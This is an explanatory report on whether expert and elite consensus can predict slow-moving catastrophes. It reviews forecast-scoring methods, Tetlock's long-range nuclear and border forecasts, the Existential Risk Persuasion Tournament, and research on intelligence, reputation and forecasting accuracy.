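# Can expert or elite consensus predict slow-moving catastrophes? The evidence and the historical record

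## What would it take for a consensus to predict a slow catastrophe?

Governments, insurers and international bodies often have to plan for harms that are decades away, and for many of these they have little to rely on except the opinions of well-informed people. When those people broadly agree, planners usually treat the agreement as the best guide available. Comparing past agreements about danger with what happened later can partly show whether that trust is deserved. The comparison needs some vocabulary, much of it from weather forecasting, where people have scored one another's warnings since the nineteenth century.

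A slow-moving catastrophe is a very large harm whose causes build up over years or decades before people feel the worst of it. One example is damage to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. For decades, industry put gases that destroy ozone into refrigerators, foams and spray cans, which did serious harm only because there were so many of them. Such a process can still end abruptly. A bank run takes days, though the bad debts behind it may take ten years to accumulate.

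### Whose agreement, and about what

Expert consensus is broad agreement among people who work on the question, found in surveys, assessment reports and the published literature. Elite consensus is broad agreement among eminent or highly able people, whether or not the question is in their field. A survey of demographers about population growth measures expert consensus, while an open letter on the same subject from prize-winning physicists and novelists is evidence of elite consensus. The two can overlap, and people often treat them as the same thing in public debate.

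*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement about major accidents, distinguishes between people whose opinions get extra weight because of their qualifications and experience and people who make especially accurate forecasts. The first group may not belong to the second. Qualified people might forecast better because they hold private information, understand the causes at work, or are good at extrapolating from past to future. An eminent outsider normally has only the last of these advantages. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only where the causes are local and well understood. Many slow catastrophes have causes that are neither, so expert judgement about them may not deserve that standing.

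People can also agree that a danger exists while disagreeing about its size, timing or cause. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the analogy of a house on a hillside. Structural engineers can use the slope, soil, foundations and storms to estimate how fast the risk of a slide rises, but they cannot name the day it will happen. If the house does slide, an engineer who only warned of the danger was right, but one who named a year and was twenty years out made a bolder claim that was wrong. Much of the dispute over famous predictions comes from mistaking one kind of claim for the other.

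The share of experts who agree is different from the probability they agree on. If nine in ten specialists put the chance of a disaster at 5%, there is a strong consensus that the disaster will probably not happen. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar category, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be very large. If such a disaster happened, the specialists would have recognized the risk, but it would be generous to say that they predicted it.

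### The four outcomes of a warning

Once someone has settled what counts as predicting a harm, every case falls into one of four boxes.

| | The harm happened | The harm did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Hit | False alarm |
| Not predicted | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Meteorologists use this table routinely, and an early case shows why they look at all of it. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States, and he claimed they were between 95.6% and 98.6% accurate. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian research centre CAWCR, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct all-clears, so 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

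Two other figures are more informative. The hit rate is the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted, which for Finley was 28 out of 51, or 55%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event, which for him was 72 out of 100. Both are needed because anybody can raise the hit rate by warning more often.

The bottom right-hand box, which counts correct all-clears, can't be filled in for slow catastrophes because nobody keeps a list of those that experts did not predict and that never happened. Glahn (2005) observed that this number is unknown even for tornado warnings. We can still calculate the hit rate and the false alarm ratio without it, but not overall accuracy.

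Misses and false alarms are also not equally bad. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists in scoring weather forecasts, accepts that deliberately over-predicting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would do great damage. A precaution is worth taking, on average, when the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the threshold is 10%. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply this to the fable and find that the shepherd boy should have called out even at a 10% chance of a wolf, although as many as 90% of his warnings might then have been false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% were false. A false alarm is therefore an error only if the people who raised it thought the harm likely.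 If they put the chance at one in ten and said so, good judgement would still produce about nine false alarms in ten warnings.

### Base rates, calibration and scores

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. In the two-by-two table, it is hits plus misses divided by all cases (University Corporation for Atmospheric Research training slides, 2018). The base rate of tornadoes in Finley's data was only 1.8%, which is why a forecast of "no tornado" was so often correct.

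Both parts of the definition can cause problems. The period matters because small risks accumulate. A steady 1% chance each year, independent from year to year, comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. The "given kind" matters because somebody has to choose which cases to count. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers. Of their 42 questions about plausible candidates, five turned out positive within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about some 200 states on each occasion, the same five would have given a rate of little more than 1%. For their questions about borders and secession, the rate was 9 in 40, or 23%. Both rates depend on a judgement about which countries were worth asking about, and anyone who wants the base rate of "civilisational disasters" has to make the same kind of judgement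 with far less to guide it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single outcome can barely test calibration, because even an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten. Useful forecasts must also give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A forecaster who gave every region a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated over the period of Finley's forecasts, but would not have helped anyone decide when to take shelter.

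Scoring rules combine these qualities in one number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

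Squaring the errors means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 90%. Reporting 90% gives an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Exaggerating to 99% to sound decisive gives about 0.098, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, and again lower is better. The two rules give similar results for most forecasts but differ on confident mistakes, which do the most harm when the event is a rare catastrophe. The next table gives both scores for an event that happened.

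| Probability given beforehand | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 100 chance gets only a slightly better Brier score than one who gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster's penalty is twice the first's. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gave the disaster zero probability, so Tetlock and colleagues replaced zeros with 1% before applying that score.

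Forecast scores need a baseline for comparison, because when events are rare, a forecaster can score well by always predicting that nothing will happen. On the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years, a rule that always answered "no change" would have had an average Brier score of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. A rule that gave every country the 12% base rate would have scored about 0.105. Nobody in 1988 knew what the base rate would turn out to be, so beating the second rule is impressive. Failing to beat "no change" suggests that the forecaster's knowledge added nothing.

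The historical record includes catastrophes, but most of its consensuses did not come with probabilities, so we can place them in the two-by-two table without being able to apply a scoring rule. Forecasting studies produce proper scores, but mostly for events well short of catastrophe. The main question therefore requires evidence from both.

### Why the record is hard to read

The first difficulty is that a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described such "self-defeating" predictions in 1936. In an example from Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, the fear that population growth would bring mass starvation helped spur advances in farming that made mass starvation unlikely. This looks like a false alarm in the table, though the people who raised it may see it as the best possible result.

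Every failed prophet can use this defence. To support it, one has to show that people acted because of the warning, that their actions were large enough to change the outcome, and that the harm would probably have come otherwise. Researchers can only estimate the last of these, because it concerns a history that did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues tried something similar when they rescored their nuclear forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, an outcome that they and the colleagues they consulted judged moderately plausible. Rescoring can show whether a verdict on the forecasters depends on a single event, but not what would have happened.

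A second difficulty is the difference between a prediction and a projection. A prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, while a projection works out what would happen if certain assumptions held. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* defines projections as conditional on assumptions about developments "that may or may not be realised". According to the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

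Even specialists do not keep to this usage. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray, 2013) reports two surveys of climate scientists, in which about 29% (2008) and 28% (2013) took "projection" to mean a description of the probable outcome. Scientists with up to five years' experience were the most likely to think that they were making predictions when they ran a scenario through a climate model (about 35%, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen years' experience). Since climate scientists themselves differ over the word, newspapers and ministries can hardly be expected to use it correctly.

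Population projections can depend heavily on their assumptions. In April 2026 the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics projected a population of 72.4 million for 2049, down from 75.9 million in its previous projection. The ONS had lowered its assumption about long-term net migration from 340,000 people a year to 230,000. Over the 22 years from 2027, that change alone removes about 2.4 million people from the projection, not counting the children those migrants would have had. The ONS states that its projections "are not forecasts", so on its own terms the earlier figure was not a mistake. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls the contrast between projections and forecasts "a distinction without difference". The ONS also recommends its projections for estimating the future cost of state pensions, which seems difficult to do without treating them as a rough guide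 to what will happen.

That goes too far, but the complaint is partly right. If no outcome could count against a projection, it would be useless to planners. The climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. suggested a solution in the comments under Bray's article, where he described projections as "what if" predictions. Once we know which path emissions took, we can put it into the model and check whether the rest of the projection was right. Experts should be judged separately on how well they understood the physical or economic mechanism and how well they guessed what governments and consumers would do, because they may have been right about the first and wrong about the second.

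The third difficulty is that people remember ignored warnings and ridiculous prophecies but forget the times a consensus was correct but drew little attention, so the cases that come to mind are not a fair sample.

### What would count as evidence

A consensus deserves credit for a prediction only if it was on record before the harm was obvious to everyone. It must also be worded specifically enough to check. Tetlock and colleagues hold forecasting questions to a "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what its words mean. "Will this country officially declare that it has nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test?" comes close to passing. "Is society heading for a crisis?" is too vague to pass, so a consensus that the answer is yes doesn't predict anything in particular.

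Given claims of that quality, the case for consensus would rest on comparisons. Disasters should follow consensus warnings much more often than the base rate, after allowing for warnings that people heeded. They should also be rare where experts had agreed that there was little to fear. This second test gets less attention, but it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to rely on experts for reassurance. Where forecasters gave probabilities, these should be well calibrated and more accurate than forecasts that assume no change or use the base rate.

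The case against consensus would be strongest if disasters happened as often after experts agreed there was no danger as after they agreed there was, or if experts predicted no better than a simple rule. A single miss is weaker evidence, because it shows only that consensus can fail, which few people dispute, and not whether it predicts better than the alternatives. A lone dissenter who turned out to be right is weak evidence for the same reason, unless one also counts the dissenters who turned out to be wrong.

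A further test of elite consensus is whether eminent people from other fields forecast as accurately as specialists. If they do, general ability may explain most of the accuracy. If they do worse, their agreement adds little to what the specialists have already said.

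## How accurate are experts when their forecasts are scored years later?

Few experts learn how accurate their forecasts were, because few people write forecasts in a form that anyone can score. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting scorable forecasts from people whose work involved predicting political or economic events, and he continued for almost twenty years. His book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is still the starting point for most arguments about experts. Most of the forecasts in it were for one, three or five years ahead, which is short for a slow-moving catastrophe. In a small side project, Tetlock also collected forecasts about the next 25 years, which he could not finish scoring until 2022.

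### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that most had a doctorate and that the group averaged twelve years' experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. For example, a question might ask whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

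Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with four alternatives. A "chimp" strategy gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, simple rules predicted that the recent past would continue, and statistical models made more elaborate use of past data. The fourth set of forecasts came from Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who represented the uninformed public. The statistical models were the most accurate. The experts did slightly worse than the simple rules and slightly better than the chimp strategy, while the undergraduates did far worse than the chimp strategy. Experts were also hardly more accurate in their own field than outsiders from other fields.

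Much of the experts' inaccuracy came from overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview about the 2017 edition, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, that much overconfidence cancels the benefit of what the experts know. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 90% when the true frequency is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. An expert who said 70% could expect a better score of 0.21.

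Readers of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* often turned "slightly better than a chimp" into "no better than a chimp". Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for British withdrawal from the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed withdrawal. Tetlock and colleagues have since protested that the book showed no such thing. They add that it also did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because it had no data on such forecasts. But Tetlock is partly responsible for the book's reputation. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the predictive value doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add over attentive reading of good newspapers is "disconcertingly close to zero".

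The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the comparison with the chimp was unfair. Tetlock had left out questions he considered too easy, on which experts beat random guessing by the widest margin. He had also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, which gave the chimp some expert knowledge. Without those ranges, the chimp might have forecast growth of a million per cent. The objection is sound, but as Collins points out, the simple rules are a better standard than the chimp, and the experts still did poorly against those.

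A stronger defence is that the experts had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, and they had no public contest to win. Many probably answered without much thought. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues accept that he did not design the study to get people's best performance.

### Experts with data and time

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) found that better working conditions did not help social scientists much. Teams of researchers received past data on subjects in their fields, including life satisfaction, political polarization, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, and made monthly forecasts for the year starting in May 2020. In one tournament 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and in another, where teams could revise their forecasts as they went along,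 120 teams made 546.

On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as a straight line through the past data or the assumption that a quantity would return to its historical average. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, the Forecasting Collaborative found. The results give no sign that understanding causes helped more than usual, or that extending past trends helped less, though both might have been expected in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

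Accuracy was higher among teams that had expertise in the particular subject, mixed several disciplines, used simpler models or worked from past data. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) gives the example of depression researchers, who were better at forecasting trends in depression. Tetlock had found almost no advantage of this kind. The findings may differ because expertise on depression is narrower than expertise on Eastern Europe, and closer to the number being forecast. The paper also reports that the scientists were less confident than lay people, which was appropriate given how the forecasts turned out.

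The predictions that reach the public in a crisis are often less careful. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, collected 719 statements that psychologists made in the media early in the pandemic about how people and society would change. The psychologists often spoke about matters outside their field, and relied on intuition and analogy. Although newspapers rarely make the distinction, agreement among such statements would be elite consensus more than expert consensus.

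### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Forecasts that look one or even five years ahead may be too short to test what experts know about slow change. Tetlock had sorted his experts by style of thinking into "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing. Some of them protested that history has irreversible trends that become visible only over decades, so questions about the next few years missed what they knew. Anyone warning of a slow catastrophe might make the same argument. Collins replies that the hedgehogs believed in different and incompatible trends, so at most a few of them could have been right. Only longer forecasts could show whether any were.

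Tetlock's side project collected long-range forecasts about nuclear proliferation and border changes. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to consider 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would secede. Within 25 years, the event occurred in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

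People counted as specialists if they had worked or published on the subject. On nuclear weapons, 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists, and on borders 9 of the 34 were. The others were highly educated generalists, who are harder to beat than the general public. The two simple rules used for comparison are always predicting no change and always giving the eventual base rate. Tetlock and colleagues give the following average Brier scores (lower is better).

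| Subject and period | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

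Across all three periods the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. The specialists only matched the simple rules over five years, when almost nothing happened, but beat them easily over 10 and 25 years. For changes that happened within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72% and the generalists 52%. For changes that did not happen, the averages were 9% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

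Specialists were no better than generalists at forecasting borders. The specialists' scores averaged 0.097 and the generalists' 0.092, a difference well within chance. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, so the future of borders was at least partly predictable.

A planner will also want to know how far to trust warnings and reassurances. Tetlock and colleagues treated a forecast above 50% as a prediction that the change would happen and one below 50% as a prediction that it would not. The first two rows of the next table come from their counts, as do the hit rates in the last row.

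| | Nuclear specialists | Nuclear generalists | Border specialists | Border generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that proved false | 23% (15 of 66) | 45% (37 of 83) | 24% (18 of 74) | 27% (41 of 151) |
| Reassurances that proved false | 2% (18 of 792) | 4% (65 of 1,711) | 9% (96 of 1,066) | 10% (214 of 2,238) |
| Hit rate | 74% | 41% | 37% | 34% |

Warnings from border specialists were about as reliable as those from nuclear specialists, but the border specialists gave too few and missed nearly two-thirds of the changes that occurred. Averaged over the three periods, about 15% of the border questions ended in change, and the rate was still 9% when a specialist had said "probably not."

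Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that make their own field important. Nuclear specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, by about 4 percentage points on average, but generalists overestimated it by 6. Border specialists underestimated how much borders would change.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the subjects is that a country needs particular materials and machinery to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. They have no comparable science for predicting when states will break up. This agrees with Rae and Alexander's conclusion that expert judgement deserves special weight only where people understand the causes well.

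The nuclear specialists kept their lead when Tetlock and colleagues scored only the hard cases, which suggests that they did more than rule out countries such as Sweden and Brazil. They led when the hard cases were just the three countries that went nuclear, although that version of the test favours anyone who gives high probabilities. More impressively, they still led when the test also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which did not go nuclear. They also led when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and as if weapons had spread from Iran to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

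The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its flaws. The measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had about a minute for each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero, so 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers had also chosen subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting, and they attributed any success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Every correct nuclear warning concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea, so the specialists' hit rate depends on three countries, however many forecasts they made.

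### Small yearly risks and the missed cataclysm

Forecasts over decades also require people to compound yearly risks, which many find difficult. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. For a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, that is 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks instead get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

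Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's 10- and 25-year forecasts with that person's five-year forecast compounded over the same periods. A 10% chance over five years, for instance, should grow to about 41% over 25 if the risk stays steady. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. The formula is the wrong standard if the risk was not steady, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022.

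The 1997 group also forecast whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat over periods of up to a century. The next table compares their average answers with the figures from compounding each group's ten-year answer.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Specialists, compounded | Generalists | Generalists, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
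| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are close to what the formula gives, while the generalists' are far below it. Some of the generalists' shortfall may come from averaging people who disagreed. If half of them had said 0% for the first decade and half 26%, perfect compounding would have produced an average of about 48% for the century, not 75%. Even so, the two groups gave very different answers for the first decade but nearly the same answer for the century, so their records to date don't help in choosing between long-run estimates.

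No nuclear war took place between 1997 and 2022. The specialists had thought war less likely than the generalists had, so they scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have done worse, scoring 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. The gap is wider on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, at 3.21 to 2.63. If war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the specialists would have done only slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.40 to the generalists' 0.37.

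Everyone's reasoning is just as good in the imaginary history as in the real one. But whoever gives the lower probability scores better if the event does not happen and worse if it does, so one event can reverse the ranking. The same would apply to any group of experts who are calmer than the public about a disaster, whose record would look excellent until the disaster happened and terrible afterward.

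Twenty-five years without nuclear war tell us little about which probability was right. The chance of avoiding war for that long would have been 28% if the true risk had been 5% a year, 78% at 1% a year, and 98% at 0.1% a year. The absence of war is therefore some evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it strongly discourages forecasters from putting tiny probabilities on things that might happen. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to an earlier article by Tetlock and others, makes the more basic objection that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods statisticians use for extreme events, because the probability of passing some threshold behaves differently from the expected damage beyond it. For example, a question about whether anyone will use a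 nuclear weapon resolves the same way whether one warhead is used or a thousand. Changing the scoring rule doesn't answer this objection, because the new rule would still score only whether the event happened. Separate questions could cover different levels of damage, but the worst levels would be the rarest, and so the hardest to score.

### Can short-run accuracy stand in for long-run accuracy?

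If catastrophes are too rare to score, planners might instead trust the forecasters who were most accurate on ordinary questions. But much of the evidence that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes from questions with near deadlines. Questions in the tournament that the United States intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015 generally looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Skill over such periods might carry over to forecasts decades ahead, but this needs to be tested.

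From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people, including experts on particular threats to humanity and superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, organisers scored the forecasts on the 38 short-run questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

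Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. That explanation is fair in one sense, but predicting a slow catastrophe requires forecasting slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There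 is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The forecasters made their most striking errors about the speed of technology, underestimating progress in artificial intelligence. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

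Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

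The experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters on AI, but further from it on climate technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, so their better result on AI might come from a habit of optimism about their own field, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Half a dozen questions are too few to settle this, but they do show that two groups with quite different qualifications for forecasting can make large errors in the same direction.

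So far, short-run accuracy in the XPT has not helped identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

Short-run skill may still matter, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on individual scores and would weaken any real correlation. But given this result, nobody can yet settle a dispute about this century's risks by pointing to one side's better recent forecasts. More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can repeat the comparison with forecasts made eight years ahead.

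## Do cleverer or more eminent people forecast better?

Governments and newspapers turn to advisers who seem clever, hold senior posts or are well known, and rarely choose them for their measured accuracy. Cleverness, seniority and fame don't always go together, and researchers have found that they relate quite differently to forecasting accuracy.

### Intelligence and effort

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the United States intelligence community's forecasting tournament. Over two years they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. The volunteers also took tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge.

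Some people forecast consistently better than others. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. The next table shows how strongly various qualities correlated with accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The signs are reversed from the original, where lower scores were better, so a positive number means greater accuracy.

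| Quality or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Time spent thinking before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Intelligence accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy and frequent updating for about 24%, based on the squares of their correlations with accuracy. The best evidence of cause and effect is for teams and training, because the researchers assigned people to these at random.

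Intelligence would probably matter more in a less select group. Every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree, and they scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of the ability to resist tempting wrong answers. The advantage of being clever also shrank with time. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which is consistent with practice partly making up for ability.

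The finding that updating improves accuracy is less useful for slow catastrophes. People who revise a forecast as the deadline approaches know more than they did at the start. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the benefit of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. An eminent person who makes one public forecast about the next fifty years gets none of this benefit unless they later revise the forecast.

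Later research found a much closer link between ability and accuracy. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave about twenty reasoning tests to 170 people recruited on Facebook, and later to another 1,194 people. Participants also forecast the future values of economic, political and entertainment statistics. The correlation between test performance and forecasting accuracy was about 0.7 in both groups. One of the most informative tests checked whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10. Six short tests, which took about 17 minutes together, predicted accuracy nearly as well as the whole set, which took 103 minutes.

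A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation, ten times as much as intelligence did in the Good Judgment Project. This is probably partly because the participants varied more in ability. The type of question may also matter, since extending a series of numbers is more like taking an intelligence test than judging whether a president will lose office is.

Merkle and colleagues also found that their tests are more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. An early version of the test in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a related paper led by Mark Himmelstein, was likewise better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, according to an article of the same name in *Telling the Future* by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. Its reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy. The final one-hour test explains 75%, but it includes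 some real forecasting questions, so part of its success comes from using people's forecasts to predict the accuracy of their other forecasts. About a third of known superforecasters still scored below the 75th percentile.

We can reasonably expect a capable adult to forecast better than someone who struggles with percentages, but these studies give little reason to expect a brilliant physicist to forecast better than a competent one. The second comparison is the relevant one for an elite consensus, because all its members are already capable adults.

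### Reputation among colleagues

Professional status might be a better guide than a test, since colleagues can see things about one another's judgement that a test misses. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) checked this with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants described their careers to one another. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer five to ten questions about quantities in their field whose true values the organisers knew. Participants answered the questions, saw everyone's answers and usually discussed them, then answered again.

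Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, although at some workshops most participants had only just met. They had apparently all relied on the same cues from a one-minute introduction. Ratings rose with years of experience at every workshop, and with publications and qualifications at some.

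These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The signs are again reversed, so a positive correlation means that higher-rated people were more accurate. The correlations at the six workshops ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

The ratings could still be a weak guide to accuracy, however. Each workshop had between 13 and 25 participants, too few to detect a modest relationship, and nine of the twelve correlations favoured the higher-rated people. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in both rounds, close to the figure for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project, though still not clearly different from zero. Burgman and colleagues also conclude that experience and publication records are unreliable guides, but they report correlations with accuracy only for the ratings.

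Discussion helped more than status did. Average accuracy improved at all six workshops, and the average of the group's final answers was usually at least as good as the first answers of its most highly regarded member, though in one workshop that member did slightly better. The questions were about present facts in the participants' own field. Reputation was a poor guide to how well people knew those facts, and it may be no better a guide to how well they forecast the distant future.

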